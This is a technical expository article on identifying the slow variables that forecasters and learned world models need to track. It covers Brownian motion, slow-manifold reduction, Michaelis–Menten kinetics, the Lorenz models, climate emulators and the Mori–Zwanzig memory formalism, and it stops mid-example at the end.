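# Finding the slow variables a world model must track to stay predictive

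## What slow variables are and why a forecaster needs them

A slow variable is a function of a system's state that changes little over the time in which most other functions become nearly independent of their starting values. Complex systems usually have only a few, and long forecasts depend on them. The classic example is a grain of pollen in water. A gram of water holds about 3 × 10^22 molecules, so describing their positions alone takes about 10^23 numbers, all constantly changing. But forecasting where the grain will be in a few seconds requires little more than its current position, its size, and the water's temperature and viscosity.

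The forecast gives the spread of a particle's possible positions rather than its path. In Einstein's 1905 theory, reviewed in *Brownian motion at short time scales* (Li and Raizen, 2012), the mean square displacement along one axis after a time t is 2Dt. For a sphere of radius R in a fluid of viscosity η at temperature T, D = kT/(6πηR), where k is Boltzmann's constant. *What Brown saw and you can too* (Pearle, Collett and colleagues, 2010) gives the average distance for a sphere with a radius of half a micrometre in water at 20 °C as 0.74 micrometres in one second and 5.7 in a minute. A whole pollen grain, about 100 micrometres across, moves only 0.07 micrometres in a second, which is too little to see through Robert Brown's lens. In 1827 Brown was watching specks of starch and fat that had come out of the pollen.

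A few numbers are enough because only the sum of the water molecules' impacts matters, and the spread of that sum hardly depends on the details. Impacts arrive about every 10^-12 seconds, according to *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion*, or some 30 billion in the thirtieth of a second that the eye can resolve. The particle's own velocity also matters little. Li and Raizen give a silica sphere one micrometre wide a typical speed of 2 millimetres per second, and the water randomises that velocity in about 0.1 microseconds, after the sphere has moved about 0.2 nanometres. Knowing the velocity exactly would therefore shift a one-second forecast of position by only about 0.2 nanometres, against a spread of roughly 900 nanometres.

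In a dish one centimetre wide, the sphere's horizontal position lasts more than fourteen orders of magnitude longer. The diffusion equation gives it a decay time of about nine months.

### State, closure and the operator that advances observables

The state of a system is a set of numbers that determines what happens next, as far as anything can. An observable is any function of that state that someone could measure or compute, such as the sphere's position, its velocity, or the mean temperature of the dish. A fast variable is an observable that soon stops depending on its starting value or settles to a value set by the slow variables.

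A few variables make a good forecasting model when their present values predict their own future as well as the full state would. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) calls this informational closure. Closure implies the Markov property, which means that the past adds nothing to a forecast once the present is known. But variables can be Markovian without being closed. For example, suppose a long tape of random digits moves one place to the left at each tick, and only the leftmost digit is visible. The visible sequence is Markovian because past digits don't help predict the next one, but it isn't closed because the full tape determines every digit to come. Finding that the chosen variables are Markovian therefore doesn't show that they include everything useful for prediction.

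The position of a particle suspended in water is Markovian only at coarse enough time intervals. Jean Perrin recorded a particle's position every 30 seconds, and at that spacing each step is independent of the last. At a spacing of ten nanoseconds, two successive positions indicate the particle's velocity, which still affects its next position. *Invariance of Steady State Thermodynamics between Different Scales of Description* (2012) gives the general rule that slow variables are Markovian without the fast ones when the fast ones relax much more quickly than the slow ones change. Otherwise, the past still influences what happens next, and a memory kernel describes that influence.

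There is a compact way to treat all observables at once. Write K for the operator that takes an observable g and returns its expected value a time t later, as a function of the present state:

(K g)(state now) = expected value of g a time t from now.

This is the Koopman operator. It is linear even when the system is not, because the later value of a sum is the sum of the later values. However, *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) notes that it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. Its eigenfunctions are the observables that K only multiplies by a factor. In the simplest model of the sphere's motion, velocity is an eigenfunction, because its expected value after a time t is exp(−t/τ) times its present value, with τ about 0.1 microseconds. Finding slow variables therefore means finding eigenfunctions with factors close to 1. One can also estimate these from data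 through the transfer operator, the counterpart of K that moves probability distributions forward in time. A set of variables is closed when K turns every function of them into a function of the same variables.

If the factor is exactly 1 at every t, the quantity is conserved (or is merely a constant). Conserved quantities are the limiting case of slow variables. An ideal two-dimensional fluid has at least two, which *Spectral Analysis of the Koopman Operator for Partial Differential Equations* (2020) gives as energy and enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls. A little friction turns a conserved quantity into a very slow one. A forecaster needs to track conserved quantities because their values differ from one run to the next and limit which states each run can reach, so a forecast that starts with the wrong energy stays wrong.

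### Slow for how long?

Whether a variable counts as slow depends on the forecast horizon. After ten nanoseconds, the sphere keeps about 90 per cent of its initial velocity on average, so a forecaster needs to know that velocity. After one second, the initial velocity no longer helps the forecast, but the initial position still does. After ten years, the initial position doesn't help either, and the best forecast is that the sphere could be anywhere in the dish.

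Getting the time scale wrong can spoil a measurement as well as a forecast. In 1900 Felix Exner tried to measure the velocity of Brownian particles and, according to Li and Raizen, got values almost a thousand times too small. The distance a particle moves divided by the time taken falls as the interval between observations grows, so widely spaced observations don't give its velocity. Li and Raizen's group later measured the velocity by trapping a three-micrometre bead in air, where velocity persists for 48 microseconds, and computing it every five microseconds.

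*Effective dynamics using conditional expectations* (2009) treats a variable as slow when the remaining coordinates explore the states compatible with its current value much faster than the variable changes. A variable that appears to change slowly may therefore not meet this definition if the other coordinates also take a long time to explore those states.

### Slow, large, predictive, important

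Slowness is easy to confuse with large variance, usefulness for prediction, and importance to people, and the four often occur together. The season, for example, changes slowly, accounts for much of the variation in temperature, helps to forecast it, and matters to farmers. But a method that selects variables for one of these properties may not find variables that have the others.

A scratch on a camera lens is as slow as a variable can be, because it doesn't change during a recording. It helps predict only itself, and nobody wants a forecast of it. A learner may still keep it, because a fixed background adds nothing to the prediction loss in a JEPA, a world model trained to predict its own encoding of the next observation instead of the pixels. *Predictive Closure* (2026) makes this point. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*,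 suspect that such a model, trained on dash-cam video, might track the clouds and neglect the traffic. Their evidence comes from a toy dataset, so the dash-cam example is a conjecture.

A variable can vary a lot without being slow. The snow on an untuned television dominates the picture, but its pattern is gone by the next frame. In chemistry, people often confuse high variance with slowness when they compress molecular simulations by keeping the directions of largest motion. Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013) warn in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* that those directions are not guaranteed to be slow, and in KID, a disordered peptide of 30 residues, they are not.

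Variables with little variance can matter for prediction. In fluid flows with strong shear, small disturbances grow and affect what follows, but models built on variance tend to discard them, as Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) show in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*. Their method considers both the variance along each direction and how sensitive the future is to it. Suppose a linear forecast depends on two independent coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of it moves the forecast by 0.1, so dropping it adds a mean square error of 0.01. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1, but each unit moves the forecast by 10. Dropping it adds an error of 1, a hundred times as much, although its variance is a hundred times smaller.

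A variable can also be important without being prominent or slow. The number that comes up on a roulette wheel decides who gets paid, but it takes up only a few pixels in a film of the casino and has no bearing on the next spin.

A forecaster wants variables that help predict the things somebody cares about at the chosen horizon. Slowness is a strong clue that a variable will help, because a fast variable can affect the distant future only by changing something that lasts. But slowness is not required, as *Exact dynamical coarse-graining without time-scale separation* (2014) argues. It gives the example of the fraction of native contacts in a protein (how many of the folded structure's contacts have formed), which is not slow in the standard sense.

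### World models and the missing slow variable

A world model is a forecaster that learns from data. It has an encoder E, which turns an observation o (a camera frame, say) into an internal state vector z, the latent. It also has a learned transition rule h, which takes the latent, and often an action a, to a prediction of the next latent. In the notation of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026):

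z(t) = E(o(t)), and predicted z(t+1) = h(z(t), a(t)).

Applying h repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout. When a single observation does not reveal the whole state, the encoder must use the history, and a good latent may then encode a slow variable that no single frame shows.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds it applied to latent dynamics models, video predictors and even predictive structure inside large policies. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reserve it for models that respond to actions. Climate emulators are neural networks that imitate a physical climate model or a reconstruction of past weather. They take in sea-surface temperatures where a robot's model takes in actions, but they run on the same loop, and a missing slow variable makes their predictions worse in the same way.

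Suppose the latent omits a slow variable that pushes some forecast quantity up by 0.01 at every step while it is high, and down by 0.01 while it is low. The omission adds 0.0001 to the squared error over one step, which barely changes a training loss computed on single steps. But the slow variable may stay high for a thousand steps. The errors would all have the same sign and add up to 10, whereas independent errors of the same size would typically add up to about 0.3. New observations might correct the drift, but a rollout receives none. At best, the model can assume an average value for the missing variable, so its long forecasts miss the slow rises and falls that the variable causes.

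Soil moisture is a real example. Rain wets the soil, which then cools the air for weeks. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) examines three emulators from the ACE2 family, which track the atmosphere and land surface temperature but not soil moisture. The emulators do well on many tests. In summer, for example, they keep 92 to 101 per cent of the five-day persistence of large-scale circulation found in the training data. But the summer autocorrelation of their land temperatures falls below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 or 12 days in the training data. They also keep only 17 to 23 per cent of the summer correlation between evaporation and rain that fell two to four weeks earlier.

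That correlation is weak, 0.043 in one training dataset and 0.078 in the other, but its source is fairly clear. Controlling for soil moisture removes 92 to 93 per cent of it in the training data, while controlling for surface temperature removes none. NeuralGCM also lacks soil moisture, yet it seems to retain realistic summer temperature memory, although it loses most of the memory of rain. Realistic output therefore does not prove that a model tracks the right variable. The decisive experiment, still to be done, is to give an emulator soil moisture and see whether the memory returns.

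A model can include a slow variable and still fail to predict how it changes. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained ocean emulators whose state includes temperature and salinity down to the deep ocean. They weighted the training loss so that the slow, deep layers would count as much as the faster-changing surface. The emulators reproduced much of the upper ocean's response to a change in Earth's orbit, but not the slow, internally driven evolution of the ocean interior. The training loss was computed on rollouts of at most eight monthly steps.

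### A small system, and the order of work

Two variables are enough to show most of the difficulties:

dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = (x/2 − y)/e

Here x relaxes towards y at rate 1, while y relaxes towards x/2 at rate 1/e. The pair (x, y) is the full state, and we want to know whether a forecaster can predict x without tracking y. With e = 0.01, y adjusts a hundred times faster than x, so the two time scales are well separated. With e = 1, they adjust at the same rate, and the equations provide no basis for discarding y rather than x.

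A forecaster first fixes the forecast horizon, because variables are slow or fast only relative to it. The forecaster then draws candidate variables from the equations where they are known and from recorded data where they are not, and tests whether the candidates predict their own future about as well as a larger set would. The last step is to compare the resulting list with a trained model's latent. If the latent omits a variable, it may be defective, or it may simply not need that variable. The forecaster can tell which only if the list was tested independently of the model.

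## Eliminating fast variables when the equations are known

A forecaster who has a system's equations can often find the slow variables with algebra alone. Once a fast variable has settled, the slow variables determine its value, so the forecaster can replace it with a function of them and discard its equation. The hard part is knowing when this is safe and how large an error it leaves.

### From two equations to one

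Let x stand for the slow variables, y for the fast ones, and e for a small positive number that sets the ratio of their time scales:

dx/dt = g(x, y, e)

e dy/dt = f(x, y, e)

Setting e to zero turns the lower equation into an algebraic one, f(x, y, 0) = 0. Its solutions form a surface, the critical manifold, on which y is in equilibrium for the current x. With x frozen, a small disturbance of y dies out if every eigenvalue of the matrix ∂f/∂y has a negative real part. If this condition holds, the forecaster solves for y as a function h0(x) and substitutes it into the upper equation, which then contains only x.

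The result is approximate, because x keeps moving while y catches up. A better surface y = h(x) is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts on it stays on it. The chain rule then gives dy/dt = h′(x) dx/dt, or

f(x, h(x), e) = e h′(x) g(x, h(x), e).

Writing h = h0 + e h1 + e² h2 + ... and matching powers of e gives one correction after another.

In the running example, f = x/2 − y and g = −x + y. The derivative ∂f/∂y is −1, so the surface attracts. To leading order, y = x/2 and x decays at rate 0.5. Substituting y = mx into the invariance condition to find the correction gives 1/2 − m = e m(m − 1), so m = 1/2 + e/4 plus terms of order e³. With e = 0.01, y = 0.5025x and the decay rate is 0.4975. The exact eigenvalues are about −0.4975 and −100.5, and the corrected rate differs from the exact slow rate by less than 10^-7.

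The correction has a simple meaning. The fast variable follows x/2 with a delay of about e, and a hundredth of a time unit ago x was half a per cent larger. (Projection operators express the same delay as a short memory.)

### Fenichel's theorem

Matching powers of e gives a formula for an invariant surface but doesn't prove that the surface exists. Fenichel gave a proof in *Geometric singular perturbation theory for ordinary differential equations* (1979). His proof requires normal hyperbolicity, which means that on a closed and bounded piece M0 of the critical manifold, the real parts of all eigenvalues of ∂f/∂y stay at least some fixed distance from zero.

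Lizarraga and Wechselberger (2019), in *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems*, give a full statement. If f and g are smooth and M0 is normally hyperbolic, then for every sufficiently small e > 0 there is a surface M_e, the slow manifold, with

y = h(x, e) = h0(x) + O(e).

It is locally invariant, which means that trajectories can leave it only through its edge. As e goes to zero, the motion on it approaches that of the reduced equation. The slow manifold also has the same stability as M0, whether attracting, repelling or mixed, as *Characterizing Slow Exit and Entrance Points* (2012) adds. If it attracts, every nearby starting point q has a partner p on M_e, and the trajectories from p and q converge:

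distance between them at time t < C exp(−λt/e),

where C and λ are positive constants.

According to *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026), a trajectory takes a time of order e|log e| to come within a distance of order e of the slow manifold. For e = 0.01, that is about 0.05 time units, while x takes about 2 time units to decay.

With e = 0.01, the point x = 1, y = 0 has its partner at x = 0.995, and the point x = 1, y = 1 has its partner at x = 1.005. A forecaster who ignores y cannot tell these starting points apart, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 per cent in every later forecast of x. The quantity that decays only at the slow rate is about x + 0.01y, which x approximates well.

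The theorem doesn't specify how small "sufficiently small" is. With e = 1 the reduction gives poor answers:

| | e = 0.01 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate, leading order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decay rate, first correction | 0.4975 | 0.25 |
| Exact slow rate | 0.4975 | 0.293 |
| Exact fast rate | 100.5 | 1.707 |
| x on the slow manifold, from x = 1, y = 0 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| x on the slow manifold, from x = 1, y = 1 | 1.005 | 1.21 |

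More terms would correct the rate, because the series in this example still converges at e = 1, but they wouldn't correct the forecast. Long after the start, x is 2.4 times larger if y began at 1 than if it began at 0, and a forecaster who knows only x can't predict this difference. The combination x + 1.41y decays only at the slow rate, but x no longer approximates it well.

### Enzymes

The best-known use of the method is Michaelis–Menten kinetics. An enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which either falls apart again or releases a product. Let s be the concentration of substrate, c that of the complex and E the total concentration of enzyme. With rate constants a for binding, b for unbinding and k for conversion,

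ds/dt = −a(E − c)s + bc

dc/dt = a(E − c)s − (b + k)c.

Setting dc/dt to zero gives c = Es/(K + s), where K = (b + k)/a. Substituting this into the upper equation gives

ds/dt = −kEs/(K + s).

The reaction speed is proportional to s when substrate is scarce and levels off at kE when substrate is plentiful. This single equation replaces two, and biochemists can use it without measuring the complex.

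Comparing rates gives a small parameter that is not explicit in these equations. At a given s, the complex settles at rate a(s + K), while free enzyme takes up substrate at a rate of at most aEs. The fraction of substrate lost before the complex settles is therefore at most about E/(s + K), which is under 1 per cent if there are a hundred substrate molecules for each enzyme molecule.

If E is larger than K, the ratio rises above 1 as the substrate runs out, and s eventually adjusts faster than c. *Data-Driven Framework for Invariant Manifold Identification in Multiscale Systems* (Muhammed, Manias and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reaction in which the two variables swap roles at about time 10. Before then, c is fast and follows the formula above. Afterwards, s is fast, with s = bc/(a(E − c)), and c is the variable to track. A list of slow variables may therefore hold for only part of a run.

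### When no small parameter is visible

Sometimes none of the original variables is slow. Lizarraga and Wechselberger give this example, with time now in fast units:

dx/dt = x(1 − x² − y²) − ey

dy/dt = y(1 − x² − y²) + ex

A trajectory that starts anywhere except the origin quickly approaches the circle of radius 1 and then moves round it at angular speed e. Both x and y change during the approach, so eliminating either would be a mistake. The slow variable is the angle, which is a nonlinear function of x and y. Lizarraga and Wechselberger also study a model of signalling between slime mould cells. All four of its concentrations take part in fast reactions, yet its slow manifold is two-dimensional.

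Chemists have developed ways to compute the split numerically. Ulrich Maas and Stephen Pope introduced intrinsic low-dimensional manifolds in 1992. Their method computes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates of change, at each state and sorts its eigenvalues by speed. It then keeps the states at which the rate of change has no component along the fast eigenvectors. The method is exact for linear systems, so in the running example it gives the slow line without an expansion in e. In a nonlinear system the eigenvectors change direction from one state to the next, and the method has an error because it neglects this change.

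Computational singular perturbation, which Lam and Goussis devised for chemical kinetics, takes the turning into account. It starts with a guess at the fast and slow directions, rewrites the equations in those directions, and measures how strongly the fast and slow parts affect each other. It then tilts the directions to cancel most of that coupling and repeats the process. Lizarraga and Wechselberger cite a proof that, from a suitable start, the surface after j rounds matches the slow manifold up to and including the e^j term. They add a way to choose the starting directions for systems like the circle.

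The method also shows which original variables take part in a fast mode. It multiplies each component of the mode's right eigenvector by the matching component of the left eigenvector and scales the products to add up to 1. In the running example with e = 0.01, the fast mode's products are 0.995 for y and 0.005 for x. With e = 1 they are 0.5 each, so the fast mode involves both variables equally.

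Spectral submanifolds can be defined without e. One linearises the system at a steady state and selects some of the eigenvectors, usually the slowest. These span a flat subspace, and many curved invariant surfaces may be tangent to it at the steady state. Delgado-Cano, Kracht and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy on slow manifolds*, define the spectral submanifold as the smoothest of these surfaces. The definition requires a hyperbolic steady state (no eigenvalue with zero real part) and no resonances, which are certain whole-number relations between the selected eigenvalues and the rest. It also ties the surface to that steady state, which limits where the method applies.

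A toy system from the same paper shows why the invariance condition matters more than the small parameter:

dx/dt = x − xy

dy/dt = −y + x²

Near the origin, x grows and y relaxes at the same rate of 1, so neither is faster. The equilibrium assumption, dy/dt = 0, gives y = x², while the invariance condition gives y = x²/3 + 2x⁴/45 plus higher-order terms. The equilibrium assumption therefore makes y about three times too large near the origin.

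### Fitting the manifold to data

Researchers can also fit a slow manifold to recordings. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) writes each variable's rate of change as a sum of a few terms from a library of candidates. On a slow manifold, y duplicates a function of x, so the regression can't separate their effects. When Delgado-Cano and colleagues applied ordinary SINDy to the toy system, it returned dy/dt = 0.649x², with no −y term. The fitted coefficients were 57 per cent off overall, yet the model reproduced trajectories on the manifold with an error of only 0.23 per cent. It would fail after a disturbance, because nothing in the fitted equation brings y back to the manifold.

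Their remedy is to fit y = h(x) first and then fit the slow equation using only the terms that substituting h can produce. They tested it on two simulated systems:

- For a buckling beam, with 4 slow and 20 fast modes, the mean trajectory error was 6.8 per cent. Ordinary SINDy had an error of 96.5 per cent, and a method that fits the manifold but keeps every polynomial term had 10.9 per cent.
- For air flowing past a wing section, they compressed 314,496 numbers into two slow and seven fast modes. The error was 0.5 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the method with every term. Ordinary SINDy's error exceeded 100 per cent.

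Most of the gain comes from fitting the manifold at all. The method requires the split into slow and fast modes as an input, and here that split came from separate analyses of the simulated systems.

Muhammed and colleagues also try to find the split between fast and slow variables. They fit equations with SINDy, estimate the Jacobian from the fit, use computational singular perturbation to identify the fast variables, and regress those on the slow ones. With dense, clean data, the root-mean-square errors in the fast variables were about 6 × 10^-5 for a linear system much like the running example, at most 6 × 10^-6 for Michaelis–Menten, about 10^-3 for a three-variable model of biofilm growth, and at most 2 × 10^-4 for a five-variable model of a drug binding to its target. The biofilm result is the most informative because the regression captured the higher-order correction as well as the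 leading term. It estimated one coefficient of the manifold as 0.06354, compared with 0.0667 from the leading-order theory and 0.06350 from the higher-order theory.

The method handled noise less well. The researchers kept between 30 and 100 of the 500 observations and added noise equal to 5 per cent of each variable's standard deviation. The method still found the right fast variables in the three smaller models, but it estimated the linear system's decay rate as 1.135 instead of 1.0025. In the drug model, it could no longer reliably separate fast variables from slow ones. The method also requires data on every state variable, which are rarely available outside a simulation.

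### Folds and jumps

Normal hyperbolicity fails wherever an eigenvalue of ∂f/∂y reaches zero. The most common case is a fold in the critical manifold, according to Krupa and Szmolyan (2001), in *Extending Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory to Nonhyperbolic Points*. The van der Pol oscillator, originally a model of an electrical circuit, has two folds. With a fast variable v and a slow variable w,

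e dv/dt = w + v − v³/3

dw/dt = −v.

The critical manifold is the S-shaped curve w = v³/3 − v. The derivative of the fast equation with respect to v is 1 − v², so the curve attracts where v is above 1 or below −1 and repels in between.

Suppose a trajectory starts at v = 2, w = 2/3. It moves slowly along the right-hand branch while w falls, until it reaches the fold at v = 1, w = −2/3. The branch ends there, and v jumps to −2, the only other equilibrium of the fast equation at that w. The trajectory then moves slowly along the left-hand branch until v = −1 and w = 2/3, and jumps back to v = 2. For very small e the cycle takes 3 − 2 ln 2, or about 1.61 time units, and the jumps take almost none of that time.

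The slow variable w alone is not enough to forecast this system. When w = 0, v may be near 1.73 or near −1.73, and w is falling in one case and rising in the other. The forecaster also needs one bit of information to identify the current branch. The system stays on a branch for about 0.8 time units, so this bit is slow, even though v is the fast variable that a routine reduction would eliminate.

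The jumps remain predictable without noise. Krupa and Szmolyan prove that the slow manifold continues past such a fold with a displacement of order e^(2/3), which for e = 0.01 is about 0.05, larger than the usual error of order 0.01. Neighbouring trajectories also converge exponentially as they pass it. The same paper covers canards, exceptional trajectories that pass a fold and then follow the repelling branch for a while.

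### Lorenz and the atmosphere

The theorem also does not apply when the fast variables oscillate without friction, because their eigenvalues then have zero real part. The atmosphere comes close to this case, with slow Rossby waves that have periods of days and fast gravity waves that have periods of hours. If the initial winds and pressures are slightly out of balance, a forecast model produces spurious gravity waves. Meteorologists therefore hoped to find a slow manifold, a set of states from which no gravity waves develop.

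Edward Lorenz reduced the problem to five equations in 1986, with three slow amplitudes and two fast ones. *The Slow Invariant Manifold of the Lorenz-Krishnamurthy Model* (2018) recounts the dispute that followed. In 1987 Lorenz and Krishnamurthy identified a trajectory that would have to lie on any slow manifold. They followed it numerically, found that fast oscillations eventually appeared, and concluded that the model had no slow manifold. Jacobs proved in *Existence of a slow manifold in a model system of equations* (1991) that it does have one. Camassa and Tin showed in *The global geometry of the slow manifold in the Lorenz-Krishnamurthy model* (1996) that a slow manifold exists locally but not globally. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what should count as a slow manifold.

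Vanneste, in *Asymptotics of a Slow Manifold*, examines the frictionless version. Call the slow amplitudes u, v and w and the fast ones p and q. The fast equations are

e dp/dt = −q

e dq/dt = p + buv,

where b is a constant and e is the Rossby number, about 0.1 for the atmosphere and 0.01 for the oceans. The fast eigenvalues are ±i/e. Setting e to zero gives q = 0 and p = −buv, and the corrections follow by matching powers as before. But the series diverges, because the coefficient of e^(2n) grows roughly like (2n)!. With e = 0.1, the size of (2n)! e^(2n) falls until the tenth power, where it is about 4 × 10^-4, and then rises. Adding further terms makes the approximation worse.

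Stopping at the best place leaves an error that is exponentially small in 1/e, and trajectories that start on the best surface later develop fast oscillations of exponentially small size. An error of exp(−1/e), for instance, would be about 5 × 10^-5 for the atmosphere and 4 × 10^-44 for the oceans. So three slow variables can forecast this model extremely well even though no exact slow manifold exists. Roberts (2018) adds that every system in the relevant class is arbitrarily close to one that has a slow manifold within a finite region. Since nobody knows the atmosphere's equations exactly, whether an exact slow manifold exists probably matters little to forecasters.

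A more practical question is whether the fast oscillations stay small. *The emergence of fast oscillations in a reduced primitive equation model* (2017) examines the larger model from which Lorenz derived his five equations. In that model, fast oscillations are absent over a range of Rossby numbers but can appear abruptly once the number passes a critical value. Beyond that value, a forecaster may have to track the gravity waves as well.

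## Projection operators and the memory left by discarded variables

A slow manifold lets a forecaster discard variables that settle quickly, but forecasters often have to discard variables, fast or slow, because nobody can measure them. Projection operators cover this case. Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed the method for statistical mechanics in the 1960s. It gives an exact equation for the remaining variables, in which the discarded ones appear as a dependence on the past and a term that looks like noise.

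### Discarding y by hand

Both traces appear in the running example:

dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = (x/2 − y)/e

Treat x as a known function of time. The lower equation is then a linear equation for y alone, and its solution is

y(t) = exp(−t/e) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ k(s) x(t − s) ds, with k(s) = (1/(2e)) exp(−s/e).

Substituting this into the upper equation gives

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ k(s) x(t − s) ds + exp(−t/e) y(0).

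This equation is still exact, and y enters only through its starting value. The memory kernel k gives the weight of the value x had a time s ago. The area under k is 1/2 for every e, but its duration is about e.

With e = 0.01, the kernel starts at 50 and has almost vanished after 0.05 time units. Since x hardly changes in that time, the integral is close to x/2, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −x/2, as on the slow manifold. Allowing for the small change in x recovers the corrected decay rate of 0.4975.

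With e = 1, the kernel starts at 0.5 and lasts about one time unit, as long as x takes to relax towards y. The integral therefore no longer reduces to a multiple of the present x, and the starting value of y also affects x for about one time unit.

A record of x can make up for the missing y. With e = 1, the factor exp(−t/e) is below 0.01 after five time units, so the solution above gives y almost entirely from past values of x. A forecaster can also do the reverse and replace an exponential kernel with one extra variable, because differentiating the memory integral z gives dz/dt = (x/2 − z)/e, the equation that y obeys.

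### The general equation

In most systems nobody can solve for the discarded variables, but the same three terms appear. Write L for the operator that turns an observable g into its rate of change. By the chain rule,

L g = sum over i of (dx_i/dt) ∂g/∂x_i,

where the x_i are the coordinates of the full state. In the running example, L x = −x + y. The operator exp(tL) then carries an observable forward by a time t, so it is the Koopman operator with its time written out.

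A projection operator P replaces any observable with its best approximation in terms of the chosen variables, and Q = 1 − P gives the remainder. Applying P twice is the same as applying it once. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) uses a simple P that sets the discarded variables to zero. In the running example, this P gives P L x = −x and Q L x = y.

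Since P + Q = 1, the rate of change of g at time t splits into two parts:

d/dt exp(tL) g = exp(tL) P L g + exp(tL) Q L g.

The first part depends only on the present values of the chosen variables. The second still requires the full system, because in the example it is y(t). To rewrite it, take the product exp((t − s)L) exp(sQL) and differentiate with respect to s. The result is

exp((t − s)L) (−L + QL) exp(sQL) = −exp((t − s)L) P L exp(sQL).

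Integrating from s = 0 to s = t and rearranging gives the Dyson identity:

exp(tL) = exp(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ exp((t − s)L) P L exp(sQL) ds.

Now apply both sides to Q L g and write F(t) for exp(tQL) Q L g. The rate of change of g becomes

dg/dt = exp(tL) P L g + ∫₀ᵗ exp((t − s)L) P L F(s) ds + F(t).

This is the Mori–Zwanzig equation, or generalized Langevin equation. Inside the integral, P L F(s) is a function of the chosen variables, and exp((t − s)L) evaluates it at the earlier time t − s. The last term depends on the starting values of the discarded variables. In the running example, F(s) = exp(−s/e) y and P L F(s) = x exp(−s/e)/(2e), and substituting these gives the equation found by hand.

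The derivation doesn't use a small e or any difference in speed, so the equation is exact for any choice of variables, even a poor one. The equation's form hardly depends on physics either. *Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* (2021) cites a 1967 proof by Philip Pechukas that an equation of the same form holds for any stationary quantity that varies smoothly enough in time.

The "noise" F(t) isn't random in a deterministic system. *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (Vijaywargiya and Biros, 2026) explains that people call it noise only because the chosen variables cannot determine it. If the chosen variables are closed, Q L g is zero, and the noise and the memory both vanish. Otherwise, finding F(t) exactly is as hard as solving the full system, according to *Data-driven learning for the Mori–Zwanzig formalism* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2021). The equation saves work only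 if the forecaster can approximate the kernel and the noise.

### What a long kernel means

For a linear system, Wang and colleagues obtain the kernel in closed form. Let A12 be the matrix through which the discarded variables affect the chosen ones, A21 the matrix for the opposite direction, and A22 the matrix for the discarded variables' effect on one another. Then

k(s) = A12 exp(sA22) A21.

Lin and colleagues compare this to an echo. The chosen variables disturb the discarded ones, and the disturbance travels among the discarded variables for a time s before it comes back. The echo lasts as long as the discarded variables can hold a disturbance. If it is still strong by the time the chosen variables have changed appreciably, at least one discarded variable is about as slow as the chosen ones. As a working rule, a long kernel means a slow variable has been left out.

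A frictionless oscillator is an extreme case, and Wang and colleagues also use it as an example. Its position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −w²x. Discarding v gives

dx/dt = −w² ∫₀ᵗ x(t − s) ds + v(0).

This kernel never decays. Velocity is no faster than position here, and a forecaster who tracks only position has to remember the entire past.

A missing slow variable doesn't always produce a long kernel. If A21 is zero, the chosen variables have no effect on the discarded ones, so the kernel is zero. A discarded slow variable may still drive the chosen ones, but with this P all of its influence is then in the noise, F(t). The forecaster should check how long the noise stays correlated as well as how long the kernel lasts.

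The formalism gives a kernel and noise for any set of variables, so it does not determine which set to use. Lin and colleagues say that researchers usually pick the variables by educated guesswork, based on knowledge of the particular system. Tian, Lin and colleagues, in *Data Driven Learning of Mori-Zwanzig Operators for Isotropic Turbulence*, found that the choice of variables strongly affected prediction errors, and that including past values reduced the errors further. *Data-driven model reduction, Wiener projections, and the Koopman-Mori-Zwanzig formalism* finds that reduced variables typically show memory unless the system has a special feature such as separated time scales or a symmetry.

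### Mori's projection and Zwanzig's

Mori's projection is a linear regression. For a single chosen variable x, it replaces an observable f by

P f = (⟨f x⟩/⟨x²⟩) x,

where the angle brackets denote an average over some distribution of states, usually the one the system visits in the long run. Zwanzig's projection replaces f by its average over all states that share the same x. This conditional average can be any function of x, however curved.

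The choice between Mori's and Zwanzig's projections matters even when no variable has been discarded. Lin and colleagues discuss the one-variable system dx/dt = −x². Zwanzig's projection onto x leaves −x² unchanged, because it is already a function of x, so there is no memory. Mori's projection has to approximate −x² by a multiple of x. If the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives −0.75x, and the remainder produces memory and noise. Tracking g = exp(−1/x) instead of x removes both, because dg/dt is exactly −g, a multiple of g. With Mori's projection, a long memory kernel may therefore mean that the forecaster has left out a nonlinear function of the variables already tracked.

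Mori's version is popular because its kernel is a matrix for each lag, computable from correlations. Zwanzig's version can represent nonlinear behaviour, but its kernel may depend on the state. Other projections fall between the two. *Regression-based projection for learning Mori–Zwanzig operators* (Lin, Tian and colleagues) shows that any regression method can serve as the projection, and that linear regression gives Mori's.

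Hudson and Li (2018), in *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, give an example in which the state-dependence matters. A particle moves under random thermal forces in a narrow, winding valley. The slow variable x is its position along the valley's general direction, and a weak force −μx pulls it towards x = 0. Zwanzig's projection averages over the sideways position and gives a force of −μx, as if the valley were straight.

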